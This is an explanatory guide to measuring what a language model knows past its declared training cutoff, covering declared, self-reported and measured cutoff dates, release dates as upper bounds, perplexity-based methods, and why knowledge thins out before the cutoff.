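# How to measure what a language model knows past its declared training cutoff

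## What a knowledge cutoff is and what there is to measure

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. It learns to predict from a large body of existing text, which its developer has to stop gathering some time before releasing the model. The model's knowledge therefore ends at some point, usually called the knowledge cutoff. Developers generally publish the cutoff as a single date. Anthropic's *Models overview*, for example, gives June 2026 for all four of the Claude models it compares. But a model's knowledge fades gradually, faster for some subjects than for others, and it can end well before or well after the published date.

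### How a model gets its knowledge

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer collects text and splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words). The developer then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next token well. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens of text for that model, which went on sale in September 2026. No one enters facts with dates attached. A model learns who won an election because storing the winner's name in its weights helps it predict thousands of sentences about the election. If few documents mention an event, the model may not be able to recall it.

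The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. The developer may then train it on more text, often more recent or more carefully selected, in a step called continued pretraining. In post-training, the last stage, the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for good responses. Post-training mostly shapes the model's behavior, including when it declines a question, but its training data also contains facts. OpenAI lists, among the data for Astra, text generated by GPT-5.6 and other recent models, work samples by experienced professionals, and user data from products such as ChatGPT. Any of these can include events that the web crawl missed.

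A model's weights don't change after training ends. Newer information can reach the model only as input, through search results, documents that an application fetches, or the system prompt. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message, and it may contain today's date. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which sets out what developers must disclose under the EU's AI Act, makes the same distinction between training data and input. It covers data from pretraining through post-training and excludes what a model retrieves during use, unless the model learns from it.

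### The dates involved

Even text collection rarely ends on a single date. The European Commission asks developers for the latest date on which they obtained training data. OpenAI answers that its own crawl for Astra ran until about May 2026 and that it collected some data no later than 6 August. Individual sources can end much earlier. The base model card for OLMo 2, whose training corpus is openly searchable, gives December 2023 as the end of the text. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) searched that corpus for text from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, and found none after November 2022.

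The declared cutoff is the date a developer publishes as the end of either a model's training data or its reliable knowledge, and the two dates can differ. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 30 April 2026, which is earlier than the end of the crawl. Anthropic described the date for its 2025 Claude 4 models as the one up to which their knowledge was "most extensive and reliable". It now publishes both a reliable knowledge cutoff and a training data cutoff, and its page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists June 2026 for both.

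A user can also ask the model for its cutoff. This self-reported cutoff is generated like any other output, not read from the training records. For *LLMLagBench*, a test with 1,713 questions about news events, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for its cutoff, and it answered September 2021. Its declared cutoff is July 2024, and its accuracy dropped on questions about events from September 2023 onward.

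Outsiders can test a model to estimate other dates, such as its effective cutoff for a particular resource. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the date of the version of the resource that fits the model best. For Wikipedia, that could be the monthly version whose wording the model predicts most easily. The RedPajama model's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the best-fitting versions dated from mid-2019.

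A measured boundary is the date at which a model's accuracy on questions about events, sorted by month, falls below a stated threshold. Testers choose the threshold in different ways. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) fits a curve to monthly scores on 9,000 four-option questions about Chinese and US financial facts, and reports the first month in which the curve has reached its lower level. For Astra, that month is June 2026, two months after the declared cutoff.

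Latest demonstrated knowledge is the date of the most recent event that a model can be shown to know, beyond what guessing explains. It depends on single events rather than averages. A model can fail most questions about a month and still know one widely reported event from it.

Release comes last, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats its date as a strict upper bound on the cutoff, except where a developer later updates the system prompt. Pęzik and colleagues accept that bound for models whose weights anyone can download, but trust it less for models offered through a company's interface, because the developer can replace the model under the same name.

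The table puts all of these on one timeline for an invented model, Heron.

| Month | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Self-reported cutoff | Heron names this month when a user asks |
| November 2024 | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia | Heron predicts this month's versions of the articles best |
| June 2025 | End of pretraining text | The developer's main crawl stops |
| September 2025 | Measured boundary | Accuracy on four-option questions falls below 40% |
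| October 2025 | Declared cutoff | The developer prints this month in the documentation |
| December 2025 | End of continued-pretraining text | The developer adds a last batch of recent articles |
| February 2026 | Latest demonstrated knowledge | Heron names the surprise winner of this month's election |
| March 2026 | End of post-training data | Contractors write the last example answers |
| May 2026 | Release | The public gets access |

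Only part of this order is fixed. A model cannot know an unforeseeable event before text about it enters the training data, and the training data has to exist before the release. For a model with frozen weights, then:

latest demonstrated knowledge ≤ end of text collection ≤ release

The other dates can fall in almost any order, partly because the web contains less text about recent months than it eventually will, and partly because developers train models in stages.

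### Reliable until when, unexposed since when

Two people asking for Heron's cutoff may need different answers. A user wants to know how long the model's knowledge stays reliable, which is until September 2025 at the latest, and earlier for obscure subjects. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, written for lay readers, describes knowledge as solid on well-covered topics and thin on anything rare, recent or niche. Reliability also ends at different dates for different subjects. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested OLMo 2 models with a cutoff around 2023 on 18 recurring facts, each phrased three ways, and found that the recency of the answers did not point cleanly to one year.

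An evaluator who wants to test Heron on fresh problems, or have it forecast events that have already happened, needs a different date from the user: the date after which Heron has no training data. That date is March 2026, but evaluators can rarely inspect a developer's records, so the safe choice is the release date in May, eight months later than the user's date.

Setting the cutoff date too late does more harm to users, while setting it too early does more harm to evaluators. A user who assumes too late a date takes stale facts for current ones. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a layperson seeking tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 whose knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022, and Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) raises the same worry about medicine. Assuming too early a date leads to little more than an unnecessary check. An evaluator who assumes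 too early a date, however, counts material the model has already seen as new, so the score partly measures memory. Too late a date only wastes some usable test items. A "conservative" declared cutoff, which a developer sets early to be safe, therefore protects users but misleads evaluators.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model Anthropic released in October 2025, has a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025 and a training data cutoff of July 2025. Li and colleagues measured a boundary in February, when accuracy fell from 37.0% on January's facts to 27.2% on February's, with chance at 25%. The estimate is loose, since the boundary moved between July 2024 and April 2025 when they resampled the questions, but it is much closer to the reliable date than to the training date. An Anthropic help page gives only the July date, so a user who relies on it will trust the model about five months it knows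 very little about. Using the February date instead can mislead an evaluator who needs unseen test material, because text from the next five months may have been in the training data.

Evaluators rely on declared dates. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-written puzzles, treats everything posted from 1 May 2026 onwards as later than the training data of six of its nine models, based on the vendors' stated cutoffs. One of the six is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for which Li and colleagues put the boundary in June 2026, with a range from March to June under resampling. If Sol knew some financial news from May, there would be no reason to assume that it had not seen puzzles from May, though this would not prove that it had. *Puzzling-Bench* describes its comparison by date as a useful check, not a decisive test.

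### What a right or wrong answer proves

A correct answer is stronger evidence about exposure than a wrong one. If a model correctly answers a question that it could not have guessed, the information was in its training data. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a question about who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Nobody could have named Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, the day before, so a model that names him without help has learned from text of that date or later. But a model that knows nothing about a tennis semi-final will still pick the winner from the two players half the time. The guess floor is the score a model would get by chance or sensible inference without knowing the events, and only results above it are evidence of exposure.

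A wrong answer proves much less. The event may be missing from the model's training data, or it may appear there too rarely for the model to recall it, a possibility that *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) raises about models trained only on historical text. Post-training may also have taught the model to decline. Li and colleagues asked Astra the same 1,800 questions, about facts from January to September 2026, in two ways. When "I don't know" was an option, Astra chose it 96% of the time. When it had to pick one of four answers, it was right 54% of the time, more than double the chance rate. Judged by its abstentions alone, Astra would have seemed to know almost nothing about 2026.

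A model's claim to know something is no better as evidence than its denial, because models can understate or overstate what they know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) therefore scores how often a model answers correctly separately from how often it says it knows the answer, and compares the two.

For the exposure question, one good answer can therefore move the estimated date later, but no number of failures can move it earlier. The latest knowledge a model demonstrates sets a lower bound on when exposure ended, and its release date sets an upper bound. For Heron, exposure ended between February and May 2026. Failures are some evidence only when the same model does well on comparable older events, a condition that *A Language Model from 1913* sets for interpreting a model's ignorance of later history. For the reliability question, the tester should count failures under ordinary conditions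 of use, because a user who gets a refusal can't use knowledge that the model holds but does not give.

### Answers and probabilities

Dated-event questions and self-reports need only the model's answers, so anyone with access to a chat window or a paid interface can use them. Other methods need the probability the model assigns to each token of a text. Pęzik and colleagues point out that this limits the approach in *Dated Data* to open models.

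The usual way to sum up those probabilities is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N, each in the light of the tokens before it,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a line on a club's web page, "Chair: Okafor", consists of three tokens: "Chair", the colon and the name. If the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. The club then elects a new chair, and the line becomes "Chair: Lindqvist". The first two probabilities stay the same, but the model gives the new name only 1/64, so the product drops to 1/512 and the perplexity rises to 8. The older version therefore fits the model better.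 A low perplexity on one version alone would prove nothing, because some sentences are easy for any model to predict, so researchers locate an effective cutoff by comparing versions across thousands of pages.

Probabilities are also the natural way to test what a base model knows. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese meant to know nothing after 1840, notes that a base model cannot report its own cutoff, and that its answers to prompts depend on how well it follows instructions as well as on what it knows. The paper instead measures surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. The test texts were year-by-year annals of events before and after 1840, and each result was divided by a modern model's result to adjust for passages that are hard for any model.

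Whichever kind of evidence a tester uses, they must turn off search and every other tool. With search on, a correct answer about last week may come from the search results rather than the model's weights. Li and colleagues give each question a fresh context that holds only the question, the options and the instructions, and their prompt states that no tools or internet search are available. That statement does not disable any tools, so the tester should also check that the request has none attached. They should check the system prompt for recent news too, since it can supply an answer that the weights do not contain.

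## Declared cutoffs, release dates and what a model says about itself

Testers should start by collecting the public evidence about a model's cutoff: the declared cutoff, the release date and the date the model gives when asked. They should take the first two from the developer's pages, because others sometimes copy them incorrectly. They should also check what each date means, since developers use the same terms differently.

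### What developers publish

Anthropic publishes the most detail, giving one date for reliable knowledge and another for training data, but it labels them inconsistently. A table on its Claude Fable 5.1 page uses "Knowledge cutoff" for the reliable knowledge date, while its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* uses the same term for the training data date. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the term therefore means February 2025 in the table and July 2025 on the help page.

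The kind of training text that dates from the months between the two dates can differ between models. According to InfoQ (2025), the public internet text in Haiku 4.5's training data ran through February 2025, the month of the reliable date. The later material presumably came from the other sources that InfoQ lists: third-party data, paid contractors, users who opted in, and text generated by Anthropic. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, by contrast, Anthropic said in a footnote to an older version of its models overview that the public internet text ended in November 2024 and reliable knowledge ended in October. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the training data contains no news from the months between the dates.

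The training date is harder to find for Anthropic's newest models. The current overview refers readers to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) for both dates, but the hub's entries for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 describe the kinds of training data without giving either date.

OpenAI publishes one cutoff date per model, usually to the day. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 18 May 2026 for its most capable model and 1 June 2026 for its everyday one, but does not define the term. An OpenAI help article uses "knowledge cutoff" and "training cutoff" interchangeably. The dates are less precise than they look, since OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra continued past the declared date. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download, is a little clearer. It gives June 2024 in a paragraph about pretraining data, so the date probably does not cover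 post-training.

Google also lists two dates, but not the same two as Anthropic. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google's *Gemini models* gave a "latest update" of November 2025 and a "knowledge cutoff" of January 2025. The update date is when Google last changed the version on offer, so it is little guide to what the model knows. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Google listed a stable version from July 2025 and a preview from September, both with a cutoff of January 2025. A new version with an unchanged cutoff may still have had new post-training data.

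Many developers don't publish a training cutoff. When Pęzik and colleagues looked up declared cutoffs for 35 models in late 2025, they found none for 12 of them. The 12 included every model they tested from Mistral, Amazon and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). They found dates for Meta's Llama models (December 2023 for Llama 3.1 and 3.3, August 2024 for Llama 4 Scout) and for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot (July 2025).

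Third-party lists seem to fill these gaps, but some of their dates come from the models themselves. One blog's list, *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), warns readers never to trust a self-reported cutoff but uses self-reports where it has no better source. Anyone who copies a date from such a list should check where it came from.

### The release date as an upper bound

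If a model's weights do not change after release, it cannot have been trained on anything written after its release date, even if the developer has published no cutoff or a wrong one. When the weights are downloadable, a tester can keep the files and be sure that every later test uses the same model.

A declared cutoff has to come before the model's release, so the release date is also a check on it. One entry in the table that Pęzik and colleagues compiled fails this check. They give 3 July 2024 as the release date of AI21's Jamba Large 1.7, and two declared cutoffs from different sources, March 2024 and 22 August 2024. The August cutoff is seven weeks after the release date, so at least one of these two dates is wrong.

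Other errors in the table are easier to miss. It lists the release date of DeepSeek-R1-0528 as 22 January 2025, but the digits in the name suggest 28 May, so the January date probably belongs to the original R1. An evaluator who relied on the January date would treat four months of possible training text as unseen. The table's date for xAI's Grok 4 is wrong in the less harmful direction. It is 20 August 2025, later than the 9 July date on Microsoft's catalogue page, *Grok 4*.

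The declared cutoffs in the table need checking too. The table gives July 2024 for gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI's model card gives June 2024. The January 2025 date for Claude Sonnet 4 is probably Anthropic's reliable knowledge cutoff, since Anthropic listed March 2025 as the training data cutoff. The November 2024 date for Grok 4 matches *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*, the documentation from Oracle, which hosted the model.

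The gap between a model's declared cutoff and its release varies too much for either date to substitute for the other. The table below uses the developers' dates where possible. Fable 5's dates come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, and Astra's launch date comes from Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Model | Declared cutoff | Release | Full months between |
|---|---|---|---|
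| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026, to selected customers | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable), July 2025 (training data) | 15 October 2025 | 7 or 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | November 2025 (latest update) | 9 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | 9 July 2025 | 7 |
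| gpt-oss-120b | June 2024 | 5 August 2025 | 13 |

An evaluator who needs material that gpt-oss-120b has not seen would have to discard 13 months of it to be safe, compared with two months for Fable 5.1.

The upper bound applies to the weights, not to what a system prompt adds. Suppose that Heron, the invented model released in May 2026, runs in a chat app, and that in July its developer adds the name of the winner of that month's election to the app's system prompt. Heron will then answer a question about the election correctly, although its weights haven't changed. A tester can check for this by asking Heron the same question through its API, the interface for programmers, with no system prompt. If Heron can no longer name the winner, its earlier answer came from the prompt.

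In its safety tests, Anthropic also reports results for its API "with no added instructions" separately from results on claude.ai, where the model follows a system prompt. It publishes its apps' system prompts, so a tester can check them for recent news.

The developer can also put a different model behind the same name. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company updated the model behind "chat-latest" on 6 August 2026, and says that it will keep doing so regularly. The release date of the first model with that name therefore doesn't show when the current one was released. Some names are shortcuts to a fixed version, or snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5*, "claude-haiku-4-5" leads to a snapshot whose name ends in 20251001. Testers should request the snapshot by its full name and record that name with their results. A snapshot's name does not always include a date. The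 default snapshot of GPT-6 Astra, for example, is called "gpt-6-astra".

OpenAI announces its changes to "chat-latest". If a developer changed a hosted model without an announcement, an outsider could notice only indirectly, for example by repeating a fixed set of questions and looking for a jump in the score. If a tester can't be sure which snapshot is answering, the only safe upper bound on the date of its training data is the day of the test.

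### Asking the model

When asked for its training cutoff, a model often gives a date that is wrong by a year or more. The next table shows some of the answers that Pęzik and colleagues collected, along with each model's declared cutoff. Where their declared cutoffs differ from those on the developers' pages, the table uses the developers' dates. The last column gives changepoints, the dates at which a statistical procedure found a shift in the model's average score on questions about news events.

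| Model | Self-reported cutoff | Declared cutoff | Changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | June 2024 | September 2023 |
| Grok 4 | October or November 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2021 | August 2023 | April 2023, August 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 (probably reliable), March 2025 (training data) | February 2023, December 2024 |
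| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | September 2023 | none | September 2023, July 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | none | July 2024 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | December 2023 | none | February 2023, July 2024 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | November 2024 | none | February 2023, July 2024 |

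Pęzik and colleagues give Grok 4's self-reported cutoff as November 2023 in their text and October 2023 in their table. Both dates are about a year too early, because the model scored about 1.7 out of 2 on questions about news up to late 2024.

Self-reported cutoffs that are wrong are mostly too early, which misleads evaluators more than users. Of the 23 models for which Pęzik and colleagues list a declared cutoff, the self-reported month was earlier for 17, the same for six and later for none. The gap was a month for a few models and nearly three years for gpt-oss-120b.

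A self-reported cutoff is still not a reliable lower bound. Mistral Medium 3.1's self-reported cutoff was November 2024, four months after its score had collapsed. Its predecessor, Mistral Medium 3, had a self-reported cutoff of December 2023, 11 months earlier, even though the two models have the same changepoints in their measured knowledge of the news.

Even a match with the declared date proves little, because the model may be copying the date from its prompt. Software wraps each request in fixed text called a prompt template, which can include the cutoff. Four of the six matches are Llama models, and their prompts may have included it. OpenAI's template for gpt-oss has a system message that gives the knowledge cutoff as June 2024. But gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, so either the cutoff was missing from the request or the model did not use it.

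OpenAI declared a cutoff of September 2021 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and the same date appears among the answers of gpt-oss-20b, OpenChat 3.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. These models may have learned the date from text that ChatGPT wrote, or from the many web pages that quote it. Pęzik and colleagues do not test this. For gpt-oss-120b, they suggest that post-training may have made the model very conservative about what it claims to know, or that its self-assessment may not match its training data.

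### How a model learns to state a year

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* provides better evidence about the cause. It concerns the current year, not the cutoff, but a model could learn to state either in the same way. The researchers used OLMo 2, a model from the research institute Ai2, which has released versions from different points in training. They asked for the current year in ten ways, such as by having the model begin a story about that year.

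During pretraining, the answers were scattered and mostly too early. The smaller model, with about one billion weights, had training text that ran to 2023, but its average answer at the end of pretraining was 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts. After fine-tuning on example answers, the first step of post-training, it answered 2023 to every prompt, and the probability it gave to its answer rose from about 6% to 60%. The larger model, with seven billion weights, also answered 2023 after this step.

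To find out what fine-tuning had contributed, the researchers repeated it on altered data. In one version they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which took out all the years and left 76% of the examples. The model still learned to answer consistently, but it now gave the current year as 2021. In other versions they added or subtracted a fixed number of years throughout the data, and the model's answer moved by almost exactly the same amount. When they added 200 years, it gave the current year as 2223.

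Fine-tuning thus taught the model to give one answer to the question, and the years in the examples determined which answer. A model that names 2223 knows nothing about that year. OLMo 2's usual answer, 2023, was right because the correct year was also the most common one in its fine-tuning data. If models learn their stated cutoffs the same way, a developer who reuses older example answers may pass on an outdated date. This would fit the early dates in the table above, although the experiments covered only two small models.

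A system prompt can change the answer without any retraining. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model with the instruction "The current year is 2023" in its system prompt, then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The model repeated the new year exactly in 94.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% for a version fine-tuned without such an instruction. Three of the larger Qwen 3.5 models always followed the prompt, while the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 followed it less than 30% of the time. The prompt hardly affected the year implied by OLMo 2's choice of verb tense. That implied year matched the prompt in only 1.7% of cases and is a better guide to when pretraining ended.

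A tester may not notice that a request contains a date. Llama 3 and gpt-oss both have a place for the current date in their system prompts, so an API that applies the standard template can insert today's date even if the tester wrote no system prompt. Some developers' APIs also do this for their own models. The date can change which year the model names, and perhaps whether it attempts or declines a question about recent news, though it does not tell the model about any recent event. Where the software allows it, testers should inspect the complete text that reaches the model. If they can't remove the date, they should keep it the same for every question, so that a test spread over several weeks does not mix conditions.

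## Why knowledge thins out before the cutoff

A model usually knows less about the last year or so before its training data ends than about earlier years. Because of this gradual decline, called the recency gradient, testers should expect scores to start falling before the declared cutoff rather than drop suddenly at it. A model's knowledge of a frequently revised resource, such as Wikipedia, can also be out of date even when its training data includes a recent copy. There are three known causes: text about an event keeps accumulating long after the event, new web crawls contain old pages, and the software that removes repeated text often keeps or deletes the wrong copies.

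### Measurements of the slope

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) used language models to write questions from each day's news between January 2020 and December 2024. The table shows how often three models chose the right answer from four options, by the year of the event.

| Model | Declared cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
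| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52.4% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 47.0% |

Each model scored three to four points lower on 2022 than on 2021, even though all of 2022 comes before the three cutoffs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost another five points on 2023, which also comes entirely before its cutoff.

Some of this decline may come from the questions. When Dai and colleagues gave the models the article containing the answer, accuracy rose to around 90%, but for most models it still fell over time. They attribute this to outdated internal representations, though harder questions would have the same effect. *NeoQA* (2025) gives a similar warning about a decline on 2,208 news-quiz questions from June 2022 to September 2024.

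The timing of the declines is another reason for caution. In Dai and colleagues' results, accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 in all the models, whatever their cutoffs. In Pęzik and colleagues' results, the first changepoint for 12 of the 35 models falls between 12 and 26 February 2023. The 12 come from nine developers and include Kimi K2, whose declared cutoff is more than two years later. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that early changepoints may mark separate training stages, but nine developers are unlikely to have ended a stage in the same two weeks. A change in the questions, or in the text available on the web, seems more likely. Testers can check by giving the same questions to a model with a much later cutoff. If its score drops at the same date, the end of the first model's training data is probably not the cause.

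*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) avoids the problem of question difficulty by counting the dated facts in a knowledge base drawn from GPT-4.1's output. The knowledge base contains 232 deaths from 2024, with fewer than 20 in each month from June onward. June is the model's reported cutoff. People die at a fairly steady rate through the year, so the drop reflects what the model knows.

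The gradual decline in accuracy also appears in newer models. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) tested Claude and GPT models with an eight-option quiz about the events of particular days. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell smoothly around its declared cutoff. Shankar suggests that training data undersamples recent events and that models can guess some events that happen soon after the cutoff, which extends the decline past the end of the data.

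Not every model's score declines gradually before its cutoff. Grok 4's score on the questions from Pęzik and colleagues stayed high until the month of its declared cutoff. On average, ten news outlets had covered each story behind the questions, so there may have been plenty of text about even the latest ones.

These studies measured the decline in knowledge before the cutoff, but none examined the models' training data, so their explanations are inferences. Better evidence about the causes comes from models whose training data is public.

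### Text about an event keeps accumulating

The day after an election, the web has only the first reports. Analyses, encyclopedia articles, court rulings and passing mentions follow over months or years. A crawl that ends soon after the election therefore collects only a small part of what people will eventually write about it.

As an illustration, suppose that the share of the eventual text that exists at a given time is

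share = 1 − exp(−age / 6 months)

where age is the time since the event. The share is 15% after one month, 63% after six months and 86% after a year. The six-month constant is invented, and real events will differ.

Models recall a fact better when more of their training documents contain it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

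People who could read the source text did best on questions about rare facts, so those questions don't seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, which suggests that training on those documents had made the model more accurate.

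The next table combines this result with the invented formula. It assumes that an event will eventually have 1,000 relevant documents and that accuracy rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in documents, which is roughly BLOOM's rate.

| Age of the event when collection ends | Share of eventual text | Documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4% | 38 | 31% |
| 1 month | 15% | 154 | 37% |
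| 3 months | 39% | 393 | 41% |
| 6 months | 63% | 632 | 43% |
| 12 months | 86% | 865 | 44% |
| 24 months | 98% | 982 | 45% |

Accuracy is only two points lower for events six months old than for events two years old. It then drops by 12 points between six months and one week, with half of that drop between one month and one week. Thin coverage alone therefore makes accuracy fall slowly at first, then faster just before the data ends.

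An event's prominence can matter more than its age. An event that will eventually have 20,000 documents has about 3,000 after a month, three times the eventual total for the event in the table. A model may therefore answer questions about a famous event from the last month of its data but fail on questions about ordinary events from a year earlier. This is one reason its latest demonstrated knowledge can be much later than its measured boundary.

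Thin coverage does not explain every gap. Shankar found that Claude Opus 5, with a declared cutoff of May 2026, seemed to know no more about events or coding package versions than earlier models with January cutoffs. If its main training text had run to May, it should have known at least some of that spring's biggest news. The gap probably has another cause, such as separate training stages.

Recall also depends on the size of the model. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the results against bibliographic databases. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the formula

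quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of weights in the model and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The formula explained 60% of the variation in quality, even though S is only a stand-in for the amount of training text on a topic.

According to this formula, a larger model can make up for having fewer documents, so two models of different sizes trained on the same text could seem to have different cutoffs. The changepoints that Pęzik and colleagues found fit this pattern. Google's Gemma 3 has a declared cutoff of August 2024 in all sizes, but the last changepoint was May 2024 for the model with 27 billion weights and January 2024 for the one with 4 billion. For Llama 3.1, the last changepoint was September 2023 with 70 billion weights and March 2023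 with 8 billion.

*NanoKnow* (2026) confirms the effect of frequency in small models with a known training corpus. All but the smallest model were more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones. The smallest may have lacked the capacity to memorize the facts.

However, the documents to count are those that contain both a question's subject and its answer. *MemoReason* (2026) compared an OLMo 3 model's accuracy on 100 real documents with its accuracy on copies containing invented names. The model's advantage on the real documents had no clear relationship to how often the real names appeared in its training data. Kandpal and colleagues similarly found that the number of documents with only the subject, or only the answer, did not predict accuracy when the two rarely appeared together. A president's name may appear in millions of documents, but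 few of them mention what the president did last month.

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest thing to direct evidence that useful text about a given month keeps arriving long afterwards. The researchers trained models on 114 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in order from May 2013 to July 2024. After each release, they measured how well the model predicted names in Wikipedia text from different months. Performance on a given month often peaked years after the model had seen that month's crawl. The researchers suggest that later crawls still contain the relevant facts, possibly because Common Crawl collects some Wikipedia pages late. Later versions of the model had also trained on more text, which could explain part of the improvement.

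### New crawls contain old pages

Common Crawl's releases contain many pages written years earlier. Cheng and colleagues measured this by looking for copies of Wikipedia articles in the training data of open models. They collected monthly versions, from April 2016 to April 2023, of about 5,000 heavily edited articles. For each article, they searched the training data for text similar to its first 512 words and kept the ten best matches.

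They then compared each match with every monthly version of the article, counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. If the closest version required edits totaling no more than 20% of the match's length, they treated the match as a copy of the article and assigned it to that version's month. If several months tied, they split the credit among them.

RedPajama's training data includes a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the data were versions from before 2023. Most came from web crawls, with a concentration around mid-2019, which matches the model's effective cutoff. The search may have understated the share of old versions because its search text came from the March 2023 copy, which favored recent matches.

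Excluding Wikipedia's own site from the training data does not solve the problem. FalconRW's developers excluded it, but copies of its pages on other websites remained. The model's web text ran to February 2023, yet the model best fit Wikipedia versions from around January 2020.

Newer models lag even further behind. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* repeated the perplexity measurement on models whose training data ended in December 2023. The best-fitting Wikipedia versions were from May 2019 for Llama 3.1 8B and September 2018 for the larger OLMo 2 model. In the text from OLMo 2's first stage of pretraining, 2008 was the most common year in phrases of the form "In [year]".

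Old copies matter less for text that people rarely revise, such as newspaper articles, because there is usually no newer version. Cheng and colleagues tested models on New York Times articles and found that perplexity began to rise with articles from early 2020, when the models' web text ended.

When a fact has changed, old text can affect a model's answers even if the model has learned the new fact. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) wrote 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers since 2000. Llama 2's pretraining data ended in September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019. Fine-tuning it on the 2022 answers to some of the questions raised its score on the 2022 answers to the other questions by up to 62%. The fine-tuning data did not contain those other answers, so the model must already have learned many of them.

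*ViAdminShift* (2026) found the same pattern in current models in tests on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. Many of the models knew about the reform, but when the prompt gave no date, 12 of 16 named only the old unit in 89% to 100% of the questions about units that the reform had absorbed into others. *ViAdminShift* suggests the abundance of older text as a possible reason but did not examine any training data. Whatever the cause, a test of changed facts can give an earlier measured boundary than a test of one-off events.

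### Deduplication can keep the wrong copies

Developers usually run software to remove repeated text before training, a step called deduplication. This should reduce the surplus of old Wikipedia copies, but it misses many. Cheng and colleagues found two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty in FalconRW's data that differed only in their reference numbers. In C4, another common training corpus, two copies of the article on Natalie Portman differed only in their spacing. RedPajama's crawl data contained ten exact copies of the article on Adam Sandler.

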